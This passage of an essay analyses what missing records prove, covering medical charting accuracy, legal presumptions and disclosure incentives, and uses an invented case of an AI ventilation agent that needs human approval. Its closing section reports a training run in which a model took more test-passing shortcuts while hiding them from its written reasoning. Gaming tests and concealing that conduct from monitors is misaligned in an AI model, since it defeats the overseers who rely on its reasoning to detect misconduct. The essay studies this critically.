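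The strength of a gap as evidence is its likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is the probability of the gap if she approved divided by its probability if she did not. The ratio is 1/3 for the handwritten notes, 1/90 for the automatic log and about 1/15 for the log with outages. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The prior odds of approval are 9 to 1, so a gap in the handwritten notes lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75% as before.

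A ratio of 1 means the gap is not evidence either way. This happens whenever s equals f, for instance if a system deletes every log after six months and the investigator looks in the eighth month. The chance of finding a record is then zero whether or not she approved. So s has to cover the whole period from when someone should have made the record to when the investigator looks for it.

The legal positions fit the same formula. The South African appeal court that called a lost hospital file "a neutral factor" was in effect using a ratio of 1, which is reasonable if the file was lost for reasons unrelated to its contents. The clinical saying "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" is correct only if s = 1, meaning that staff never forget to record a step and nobody loses a record.

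A second missing record can add to the evidence if it would have come from an independent source. Suppose the employee also normally emails the porter after approving a shut-off, the porter has no email, and that gap too has a ratio of 1/3. The odds, which were 3 to 1 after the handwritten notes, fall to even. But if the emails to the porter are generated from the employee's notes, one lapse explains both gaps and the second adds no evidence.

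### What can be said without assumptions

An investigator who trusts none of these inputs can still draw a limited conclusion. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) recommends starting with no assumptions about why data are missing. If 80 of 100 shut-offs have a true approval on file, the employee approved between 80% and 100% of them, since she may have approved all or none of the other 20.

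The width of this range is the share of missing answers, here 20 percentage points. More data of the same kind would not narrow it, since 800 approvals for 1,000 shut-offs would give the same bounds. The lower bound also assumes that all 80 entries are true, and if as many as 5 might be false, it drops to 75%.

Bounds on the whole set do not help much with a particular night. If the night of the injury is one of the 20 without a record, the probability that she approved could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Bounds can also be too wide to be useful, as the statistician William Cochran came to think about similar worst-case calculations for surveys.

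Manski treats the bounds as a starting point. Researchers can add assumptions and see how much each narrows the range, but "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". Suppose the same employee handles a second building, where 95 of 100 shut-offs have a true approval on file. If she approves at the same rate in both buildings, that rate must be at least 95%. Assuming equal rates is doubtful if the first building's agent makes more of its requests at night.

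Better evidence can narrow the range without this drawback. If telephone records confirm 12 of the 20 missing approvals and rule out 3, the employee approved between 92% and 97% of the shut-offs. Manski considers "missing at random" rarely credible for data collected by passive observation, and company logs are data of this kind. The Slovenian survey shows that an assumption with weak support can still be nearly right.

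### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions within a plausible range and checking whether the conclusion still holds. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random ordinal independent variable* (2025) treats it as one of two ways to get a sound estimate when data are missing not at random, along with finding additional data.

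The following table gives the probability that the employee approved, despite the gap, for several values of p. It keeps f at 0.1.

| Probability before the search (p) | Handwritten notes | Automatic log, down 5% of the time | Automatic log, never down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 70% | 44% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 75% | 37% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 87% | 52% |

If the employee almost always approves, then even with the best log, a gap is about as likely to mean that the log missed her approval as that she never gave it. Her past conduct can therefore matter as much as the quality of the records.

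The rate of false entries, f, matters much less than the rate of missed approvals. With p = 0.9 and the automatic log that is never down, raising f from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the answer only from 9% to 15%. But with f at 0.1, the answer is 33% if the log misses five approvals in a hundred instead of one, and 1% if it misses one in a thousand. An investigator with limited time should find out how often the log misses approvals.

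With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the turning point is s = 0.9. The employee probably approved if the system captures fewer than nine in ten approvals, and probably did not if it captures more. An investigator may not need an exact figure for s if all plausible values lie on the same side of 0.9.

### Cases chosen because someone was hurt

The 90% figure describes ordinary shut-offs, but investigators are examining this one because a resident was injured. If the employee prevents some injuries by checking whether anyone is at home before she approves a shut-off, unapproved shut-offs will be more common among injury cases than among shut-offs in general.

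Suppose an injury is five times as likely when she has not approved. Before anyone opens the file, the odds of approval fall from 9:1 to 9:5, a probability of about 64%. If the record is handwritten notes, the gap lowers that to about 38%, compared with 75% on an ordinary night, so the same blank page now favours the resident. If the record is an automatic log that is never down, the gap lowers it to 2%.

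This adjustment can lead to circular reasoning. The factor of five assumes that approval protects residents, so a court cannot use the result to prove that the lack of approval caused the injury. If the approver grants every request without looking, an injury is as likely with approval as without it, and the starting figure should stay at 90%.

Selecting cases by the quality of their records can also bias the sample. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in a severely ill category had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in the healthiest one, so researchers who keep only well-documented patients end up with sicker ones. In the ventilation case, the bias could make the company look better than it is, because an investigator who estimates p only from shut-offs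 with complete paperwork may be looking at the nights when everyone was careful.

### Guesses, bus companies and the burden of proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces much of the criticism of using probability in court to Laurence Tribe's work in 1971. Critics have objected that the probability of liability is hard to assess, and that calculating it dehumanises trials and misdescribes how courts evaluate evidence.

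The most serious problem for an incident investigator is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Perhaps nobody knows how often this employee approves requests or how often the logger fails, and a figure such as 37%, calculated from three guesses, can look like a measurement.

People who refuse to use numbers are still guessing, though. Someone who says the gap proves the employee did not approve assumes that the records are complete, and someone who calls the gap meaningless assumes that s equals f. The formula lets investigators challenge these assumptions separately. They can also measure some of the inputs, for instance by comparing records with independent evidence of what people did.

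The inputs also have to agree with the rest of the file. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the handwritten system should have an approval on file for 64% of shut-offs, and the automatic log that is never down should have one for about 90%. If the real share is 80%, at least one of the inputs is wrong. This check cannot determine all three inputs, and the measured values could change once people know that gaps will be penalised. An honest report would give a range and name the input it depends on most.

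Courts also resist deciding an individual's liability from general frequencies. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* sets out the standard example. A bus hits a pedestrian on a route where the Blue Bus company runs 80 of the 100 buses, and the only witness cannot say whose bus it was. The probability that it was a Blue Bus is 80%, yet most people think this is not enough to hold the company liable.

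The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case that the injured plaintiff lost. The law professor Daniel Shaviro argued that courts should let verdicts stand even when they rest only on statistics. Callen replied in *Adjudication and the Appearance of Statistical Evidence* that Shaviro's criticism of *Smith* relied on flawed assumptions about proof.

The objection has some force against p, which is a general frequency like the share of blue buses, but less against the gap in a good log. Blue Bus would have run 80 of the 100 buses whichever company's bus hit the pedestrian, whereas the log would almost certainly contain an entry if the employee had approved the shut-off, so the gap is evidence about that particular night. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* similarly limits the problem to a single base rate and accepts that several rates and conditional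 probabilities together can be strong evidence of causation.

This reply does not justify relying on the 75% figure for handwritten notes. That figure is high only because the employee usually approves, and the gap itself is evidence that she did not. A court would have good reason to ask for more specific evidence, such as her testimony or a telephone record, before finding that she approved.

The last objection is that a probability does not determine who should lose, because the formula cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose an investigator puts the chance of approval at 37%. If the resident has to prove on the balance of probabilities that nobody approved, the 63% chance that nobody did would be enough on the numbers alone. If the chance of approval were 75%, the resident would lose on that point unless the law moved the burden to the company, as Florida's did to the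 hospital in *Valcin*.

That objection is correct, but the calculation still helps whoever writes the rule, because it shows how often a presumption would be wrong. On the invented figures for ordinary nights, a presumption that unrecorded approvals never happened would be wrong for about one gap in eleven with the automatic log that is never down, and for three gaps in four with handwritten notes. A legislature might accept even the higher error rate to encourage better records, but it would then need evidence that the presumption improves them.

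## How closely records match what people did

Medical researchers have measured how often staff take a step without recording it, and how often they record a step that nobody took. They compare the records with an independent source, such as an actor posing as a patient, an observer at the bedside or a camera. In most of these studies, staff failed to record much of the work they did, and in several they also recorded work that the independent source did not show.

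### Work that staff did and did not record

*How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) compared medical charts with actors' reports of the same visits at two American clinics for military veterans. The actors visited 20 randomly chosen doctors, who treated them as ordinary patients. Each actor portrayed a patient with one of four common conditions, such as diabetes or low back pain. After each visit, the actor filled in a checklist of the questions, examinations, diagnoses and treatments that good care required, and reviewers searched the chart for the same items. Over 160 visits, the doctors met 68% of the criteria according to the actors and 54% according to the charts.

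The charts recorded 70% of the necessary care that the actors reported. When an actor reported that the doctor had not done something, the chart showed it as done 19% of the time. Some of those entries may be accurate, since a doctor can watch how a patient walks without the patient noticing.

*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a similar shortfall, with a quality score of 65.6% from the charts and 76.2% from the actors. It appears to describe the same 160 visits, so it isn't independent confirmation. The doctors also answered written cases that matched the actors' stories and scored 71.0%, which is closer to the actors' figure than the chart score is. Courts tend to distrust a doctor's account of her usual practice when the chart is blank. Given these figures, such an account may be a better guide than the chart to how doctors work on average,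 though it can't show whether one of them forgot something on a particular day.

Records omit some kinds of step much more often than others. In *How Valid Are Medical Records and Patient Questionnaires for Physician Profiling* (Stange, Zyzanski and colleagues, 1998), research nurses watched 4,454 visits to 138 family doctors. The records seldom listed services the nurses had not seen. They captured a moderate share of examinations, laboratory tests and immunisations, but only a low share of advice about health habits. Questionnaires that patients filled in on the way out captured the advice more reliably than the records did. Laboratory tests were probably recorded more often than advice partly because they generate their own paperwork. An approval given by telephone is more like advice, because it usually generates none.

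How closely a record matches events also depends on who writes it. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two South Australian hospitals, where a junior doctor takes notes while a senior one talks. The discussions contained 1,230 major points, defined as those whose omission could seriously affect the patient or delay discharge. The notes omitted 28.3% of these points and got another 4.1% wrong. In one case, the team decided to remove a urinary drain, but the instruction in the notes was to leave it in. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be less accurate.

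Individual note-takers recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the major points correctly, and time in the job did not explain the difference. A company-wide average could therefore be badly wrong for the employee who was on duty during the incident.

Sometimes a record exists but the reader can't get to it. Burnett, Deelchand and colleagues (2011), in *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics*, asked surgeons at three British teaching hospitals to note each time they lacked information they needed. This happened with 175 of 1,161 patients, or 15%, and the rate ranged from 4% at one hospital to 27% at another. Only 18 patients had no file. Often the problem was that a test result was in another computer system or a doctor didn't have the right password. The 15% therefore measures how often surgeons lacked information, and the rate at which staff failed to record it could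 be much lower.

Burnett and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of missing hospital records. Hospitals that had carried out a full audit reported that 3.3% of records were missing, while hospitals that had only estimated the rate reported 0.3%. An investigator who wants to know how often a company's logs fail should therefore ask for a count rather than an estimate.

### Entries for things that nobody saw

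Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers shadow nine emergency medicine residents at two teaching hospitals. The residents thought they were in a time-and-motion study. Across 180 encounters, the observers noted every physical examination, and the researchers used audio recordings to identify every symptom discussed.

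The typical chart listed symptoms in 14 body systems, but the typical recording supported five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems on the charts. Much of the gap came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When that phrase is excluded, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 physical examination entries that an onlooker could have checked.

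The doctors did not necessarily invent the rest. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who could miss a quick manoeuvre, and a doctor might return to a patient when no observer was around. Three more doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose.

Entries about the part of the body relevant to a patient's complaint were much less likely to be unconfirmed than entries about other parts. Across the three groups of complaints compared, 7 of 101 entries about the relevant part lacked support, against 75 of 155 about other parts. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, for example, 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. If approvers behave similarly, a recorded approval of a dangerous action, such as cutting off someone's air, deserves more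 trust than a routine one, such as the twentieth approval that night to dim a corridor light.

These percentages can't be used directly in the updating formula because they are the share of entries that were true, while the formula uses the share of untaken steps that somebody recorded anyway. The clinic study provides that figure (19%) because its reviewers also counted steps that nobody took or recorded.

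The World Health Organization introduced its surgical checklist in 2008 as a set of points for the team to confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the boxes that nurses had ticked in the electronic record. The video showed teams completing 47% of the items, but nurses had ticked 89%. Teams carried out the closing part of the checklist in 36 operations and nurses recorded it in 42, so nurses recorded it for at least six of the nine operations in which the team hadn't done it.

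The video scoring credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine, but almost never said so. They counted instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early to qualify. Many of the unsupported ticks therefore describe real work, and some are wrong only about its timing.

The mismatch is harder to explain away for introductions, because they have to be spoken. Teams made them at the proper stage in 3 of the 45 operations, but nurses ticked the box in 43. What teams did and what nurses recorded matched in only five operations, so 40 of the 42 operations without introductions had a tick. The same checklist also left out checks that were done. Teams confirmed the patient's identity before the anaesthetic in all 45 operations, but the record shows this for only 39.

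*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports on 51 operations observed at a Canadian hospital, where nurses often ticked the checklist boxes before the steps took place. Teams rarely held the closing debrief, but its boxes were ticked every time nurses showed the researchers the screen, so an audit of those records would not have revealed the missing debriefs.

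### What the measured rates do to the estimate

Of every 100 care criteria at the veterans' clinics, the doctors met 68, according to the actors. The charts recorded about 48 of those and omitted about 20. Of the 32 criteria that the doctors did not meet, the charts recorded about 6 as done and left about 26 blank. The charts therefore showed 54 criteria as done, which matches the score that Luck and colleagues reported.

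Of the 46 steps with no entry, the doctor had taken 20. A missing entry therefore lowers the probability that the doctor took a step from 68% to 44%. An investigator who treated every unrecorded step as not taken would be wrong about more than four in ten of them.

Suppose the employee in the ventilation case approves 90% of shut-offs and records her approvals about as reliably as those doctors. A missing record then lowers the probability that she approved the shut-off from 90% to 77%, close to the 75% from the invented figures for handwritten notes. Her own record-keeping habits could change this a good deal. Assuming that 10% of unapproved shut-offs have a false approval on file, the probability is 87% if she records approvals as unreliably as the worst of the Australian note-takers, and 53% if she records them as reliably as the best.

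False entries weaken the evidence from a present entry more than the evidence from a missing one. In the clinics, finding an entry raises the probability that the doctor took the step from 68% to 89%. If nobody had made false entries, it would rise to 100%. In Copenhagen, a tick for introductions was almost no evidence that the team had made them. The chance that they had was 3 in 45 before anyone looked at the record and 3 in 43 after finding a tick. An approval screen with "approved" already selected could easily produce an equally unreliable log, and the company could not use it to show that its employee had made a decision.

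These figures support the German Federal Court of Justice's refusal, in the midwife's case, to treat an entry as true until someone disproves it. They are a weak argument against the Green bill's presumption about recorded content, because that presumption concerns entries that count against the doctors whose files contain them, and people have little reason to invent such entries.

A missing diagnosis can be even weaker evidence than a missing step. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* (Ford, Rooney and colleagues, 2020) tabulates studies that compared family doctors' diagnoses of anxiety, depression and dementia with interviews, screening tests or expected numbers of cases. Between 16.5% and 64.5% of patients with the condition had been diagnosed. The lowest figure was for anxiety in Dutch practices and the highest for dementia in Glasgow nursing homes.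 Between 22% and 97.2% of patients without the condition were correctly not diagnosed, though the 22% comes from a study of doctors' ratings rather than their files.

In the Dutch anxiety study, 97.2% of patients without anxiety had no anxiety diagnosis in their files. If 20% of patients have anxiety, a file without the diagnosis lowers the probability that a patient has it only to 18%, while a file with the diagnosis raises it to 60%. Most patients with anxiety had no recorded diagnosis, and the capture rate doesn't distinguish doctors who never noticed the anxiety from those who noticed but didn't write it down. An empty alarm log from an AI monitoring system is similarly ambiguous, because the monitor may have failed to detect the problem.

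Incomplete records can also hide a pattern across many cases. Ford and colleagues give an invented example in which 60% of patients with one condition also have another, but the recorded diagnoses show only 33%. For the same reason, an analyst checking a hundred buildings could miss a real link between unapproved shut-offs and injuries.

### Notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, still omit things even though they don't get tired or interrupted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial products on 142 consultations, 40 of them written by the researchers, and collected 565 notes. An AI model proposed possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, and 15.4% had an omission.

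Some of the errors were false records of the kind that Berdahl and colleagues counted. Two of the three products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations, where nobody could have performed one. In one of these calls, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". Another error was recording that the patient had received a treatment that the clinician had explicitly retracted.

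The 31.3% depends on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model accepted 79.0% of the same candidate errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians, working blind, confirmed 32 of the 33 accepted errors they checked. One of them also considered nine rejected errors genuine, so the 31.3% is probably conservative. Results from human reviewers also depend on the standard used. In the Copenhagen study, the nurses' figures would have been much better if silent checks had counted.

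It is also hard to say whether the scribes are worse than people. HealthDay (2026) describes a comparison in which notes from 11 AI tools scored below those of 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, but the scores measured quality, not the number of false entries. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. The 565 notes that Fox and colleagues examined themselves were drafts, so their count includes errors that a doctor would catch before signing.

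*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* may have the most instructive result for an investigator. It tested an AI scribe on simulated interviews about patients' medicines. With video, the scribe omitted 10 of 2,160 pieces of information. With sound alone, it could not record what was visible only on camera. It omitted 358 pieces, and its accuracy on the strength and form of each medicine fell from 97% to 28%.

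An approval log has the same limit. It may capture 99% of the approvals that employees click on a screen and none of those given by telephone. If one approval in ten comes by telephone, the log captures about 89% of all approvals. Under the earlier assumptions for an automatic log that is never down, if the log has no record of an approval, there is then a 52% chance that the employee approved, instead of 9%. An investigator should find out which kinds of approval a log could record before relying on its low failure rate.

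### Oversight records for AI systems

These medical rates are only a rough guide to AI oversight, and public documentation of AI systems may not help much either. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The entries cover details such as a system's users, capabilities, data sources and developer, but the paper argues that the register obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems need in practice.

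The register has no field for the name of the official who could overrule a system, so an investigator who didn't find the name there could infer very little from its absence. Das and colleagues studied what departments had written and did not watch officials at work, so their results can't show how often a human check goes unrecorded, or how often a recorded check was only a click.

A company could measure both by copying the methods of the medical studies. For the ventilation agent, researchers might follow every approval request in several buildings for several months, recording screens and phone calls with the staff's consent. One team would use the recordings to determine whether the employee approved each shut-off. Another team, without access to the recordings, would check the log for an approval of each one. They would report the results separately for day and night, for clicks and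 calls, and for each employee, and check the log again after six months to see which entries remained.

The recordings would also show whether the employee opened the details of a request before approving it. For a stricter test, the researchers could add some false requests, much as Luck and colleagues sent in actors. One could be a request to stop the fans in an occupied flat, with the command disconnected so that nothing happens. The employee should refuse it. If she approves it within two seconds, she probably hasn't read it, even though the log accurately records her approval.

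The rate of false approvals would be the hardest to estimate, because refusals are rare. If employees approve 90% of requests, a study of 400 requests would include only 40 unapproved ones. If 4 of those had a false approval on file, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 23%. The false requests would also help, since most of them should be refused.

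## Whether penalties for gaps produce honest records

An investigator who knows how often an employee forgets to record her approvals can estimate what a missing record means. Once the employee learns that gaps will count against her, she may keep records differently, and the old figures would then no longer apply.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated a medical version of this problem. If family doctors measure cholesterol only in patients who seem at risk, patients without a measurement are probably healthier, and a model that predicts heart disease can use the missing value as a signal. Doctors who find out that the model does this may start choosing different patients to measure.

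Groenwold generated data for 20,000 simulated patients, about a third of whom had the outcome to be predicted. The risk depended on two factors, one of them unobservable. The other was missing for about half the patients, mostly those at low risk. Groenwold built a model that treated a missing value as a signal, then applied it to 20,000 new patients under different recording habits.

The c-statistic measures how well such a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gave a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

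Under the original habits, the model scored 0.699. It scored 0.541 when a random half of the values were missing, and 0.500 when all were missing, because it gave every patient the same risk. When every value was on file, it scored 0.663, but its predictions were about ten percentage points too high on average, because it had learned that a patient with a measurement was probably sick, which was no longer true.

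Groenwold expects doctors' habits to change less if they cannot see which inputs the software uses. A court cannot hide its rule about missing records, because it has to publish the rule and lawyers will explain it to their clients. A court that bases a presumption on past records should therefore expect the presumption to become less accurate. That may be acceptable, since one purpose of the presumption is to change how people keep records. If every company started logging its approvals truthfully, courts would have few gaps left to interpret.

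The simulation does not show which change to expect, because Groenwold chose the new habits instead of deriving them from anyone's incentives. Economists have studied those incentives, usually using the example of a firm that must decide whether to publish a test result.

### Why firms publish results, and why some stay silent

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that firms may publish even poor results when no law requires it. Suppose every firm has tested its product, everyone knows this, and the scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If all firms kept quiet, buyers would assume an average score of 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume an average of 2 among the silent firms, so firms with a 3 would publish. The average among the remaining firms would be 1.5, so firms with a 2 would publish too. Only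 firms with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and buyers would correctly take silence to mean the worst score.

This chain of reasoning, known as unravelling, requires that firms can prove their results cheaply and that buyers know the firm has a result and understand what silence means. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

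Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a share q of firms have tested their products. A tested firm can prove its score, but an untested firm can't prove that it never tested. Every firm wants buyers to think its score is as high as possible.

Let t be the average score of all the silent firms. Buyers assume a score of t for any firm that says nothing, so a tested firm publishes only if its own score is above t. The untested firms, which are all silent, make up 1 − q of all firms and have an average score of 1/2. The tested firms that stay silent have scores between 0 and t, so they make up qt of all firms and average t/2. Since t is the average over both groups,

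t = [(1 − q)(1/2) + qt(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)]

If half the firms have tested, t = 0.707/1.707, or 0.41, so tested firms with scores below 0.41 stay silent. If nine in ten have tested, t = 0.316/1.316, or 0.24. If all have tested, t is 0, which is the result Grossman and Milgrom found.

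Among firms that disclose no result, the share hiding a poor one changes even more than the threshold does. It rises from about 29% when half of all firms have tested to about 68% when nine in ten have.

Suppose the software firm in the ventilation case cannot produce a report on whether its agent waits for approval. If few firms run such a test, the missing report is weak evidence of a bad result. But if the investigator finds an invoice from a testing laboratory, the firm can no longer credibly claim that it never tested the agent, and a court could reasonably suspect that the result was bad. A regulator could get similar evidence about all firms by requiring them to register each test before they run it, as medical researchers register clinical trials.

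### How people read silence

Unravelling also depends on how well people interpret silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. They paired 324 participants for 45 rounds, with new pairs in each round. One player, the sender, saw a random whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

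If both players reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers would always guess 1 when a sender said nothing. In fact, senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 usually did better by saying nothing.

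Receivers guessed too high even given how senders actually behaved. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender stayed silent, while the withheld numbers actually averaged 2.6.

Neither raising the payments tenfold nor letting people take turns in both roles improved the guesses. Telling players the true number after every round did help. Their average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Near the end, players saw summary figures on how often senders had reported each number, but these had no clear effect.

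Jurors are like the players who received no feedback. They may consider a missing record once in their lives and never learn what it contained. An auditor who often recovers missing files could learn much faster. These results are a reason to tell jurors explicitly what they may infer when a company has withheld a record, since they may otherwise be too generous to the company.

The results give less support for treating gaps harshly in general. Silence in the experiment was always a choice, and the receivers knew it. A broken logger may cause a missing approval, so someone who treated it as the worst possible news could make the opposite mistake and be too suspicious. Also, most participants were students playing for about $27 each.

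### What record-keepers can do about a penalty

If gaps count against a company, it and its staff may respond in any of these ways:

- They take the required step more often and record it when they do.
- They write more entries, including entries that nobody needs.
- They record steps that they did not take.
- They stop making records, if the law punishes only those who destroy them.
- They avoid tests that might produce an unwelcome result.

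Lawmakers hope for the first response, but it is hard to distinguish from the third in a company's files. In the earlier invented example of handwritten approvals, the employee approves 90% of shut-offs, records 70% of her approvals, and has a false approval on file for 10% of the shut-offs she did not approve. If the company then starts to penalise missing entries, an honest employee takes more care and records 95% of her approvals. A dishonest one fills in the blanks at the end of each month, whether or not she approved, so that approvals are on file for 95% of the shut-offs she approved and 90% of those she did not.

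| | Before the penalty | Honest response | Dishonest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-offs with an approval on file | 64% | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Chance that she approved, if an approval is on file | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that she approved, if none is on file | 75% | 33% | 82% |

An approval in the dishonest employee's files is almost worthless as evidence, because she approves 90% of shut-offs anyway. A gap has also lost most of its meaning, since it now usually marks an approval she overlooked when she filled in the blanks. An auditor who only counts entries would still prefer her files.

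The medical studies found many unsupported ticks on surgical checklists, but they did not test whether a penalty makes false ticks more common.

Penalties do not always prevent gaps either. Despite the German presumption, the expert in the 2014 intensive-care case suspected that many teams never recorded a common drug. Staff who forget an entry in an emergency are probably not thinking about lawsuits.

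#### Keeping fewer records

A company can also avoid penalties for lost records by making fewer records, since neither Rule 37(e) in the United States nor Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive is aimed at records that nobody made.

*The Documentation Paradox* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, July 2026), by Patrick Meson, a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, advises companies that use AI to adopt "records minimization by design". A meeting used to produce one set of approved minutes. With an AI notetaker, it also produces a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, a history of prompts and several drafts. An opponent in a lawsuit can demand all of these and look for contradictions with the minutes. Using the notetaker may also waive the company's right to keep legal advice confidential. And once the files exist, deleting them routinely can count as destroying evidence (spoliation).

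Meson therefore wants companies to decide in advance which document is the official record and to set their software to make fewer lasting copies of anything else. AI notetakers would be off by default in legal, board and personnel meetings, and the software would delete transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed schedule. For routine meetings, a named person could instead review the AI's summary and adopt it as the official record, after which the raw material would expire.

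The advice allows a company to minimise only the records that the law does not require it to keep. The company must delete consistently, monitor the process, and stop as soon as it has a duty to preserve evidence. Meson cites the sanctions against Google in its dispute with Epic Games, which followed unmonitored automatic deletion. Meson also cites more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021 against financial firms whose staff did business over unapproved channels.

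This is reasonable advice for ordinary meetings, where most transcripts have no bearing on safety. It is more worrying for an AI agent's prompt logs. In the ventilation case, those logs might be the only evidence of whether the agent asked for approval, and probably no statute requires the property company to keep them. As long as nobody had complained, the company could delete them every week and still comply with every limit Meson sets. The limits protect an injured person only where another law requires a company to make and keep specific safety records.

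#### Not running the test

A firm can avoid a bad test report by never running the test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this choice. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, at a cost that varies between firms. It must publish whatever it learns under mandatory disclosure but may withhold it under voluntary disclosure.

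The worked example about safety scores gives a simplified version of their argument. Suppose a firm's income depends directly on the score that buyers believe it has. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers assume that a silent firm is untested and give it the average score of 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing from the test. If firms may hide bad results and half of all firms have tested, an untested firm gets 0.41. A firm that tests gets its own score when that is above 0.41 and 0.41 otherwise, which averages 0.59. The test is then worth 0.17, so the firm will run it if it costs less than that.

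In the full model, testing has some value to a firm even under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. But the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society could be better off under either system, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers the unfavorable results, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so gives buyers more of the favorable ones.

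The result changes under strict liability, where a firm must pay for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Buyers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to learn the risk, because it pays for the harm.

In the model, the courts always make the firm pay for the harm, whether or not it ran a test. Under the EU product liability directive, however, an injured person normally has to prove a defect, and the firm's own test report may be the best proof available. A firm could therefore still prefer not to test.

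### The training run that hid its shortcuts

A penalty can also make a record look better while the conduct it describes gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

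Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage about a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, in which mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused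 the drop. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The comparison with human record-keepers holds in one respect. When a penalty depends on an admission, a record-keeper will tend to leave the admission out if that is easier than changing the conduct. A company would create the same incentive if it disciplined employees for writing "not approved" but never checked whether approval had been given.

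A rule against gaps works differently from the training run because it penalises missing entries. An employee can most easily avoid that penalty by writing a false approval, whereas the model avoided its penalty by writing less. The closest legal parallel to the training run is a rule that increases the penalty for honestly recording something bad. The Green group's bill in Germany might do this by holding doctors to their own records of mistakes. Since blanks already count against doctors, they would then be more tempted to falsely record good treatment.

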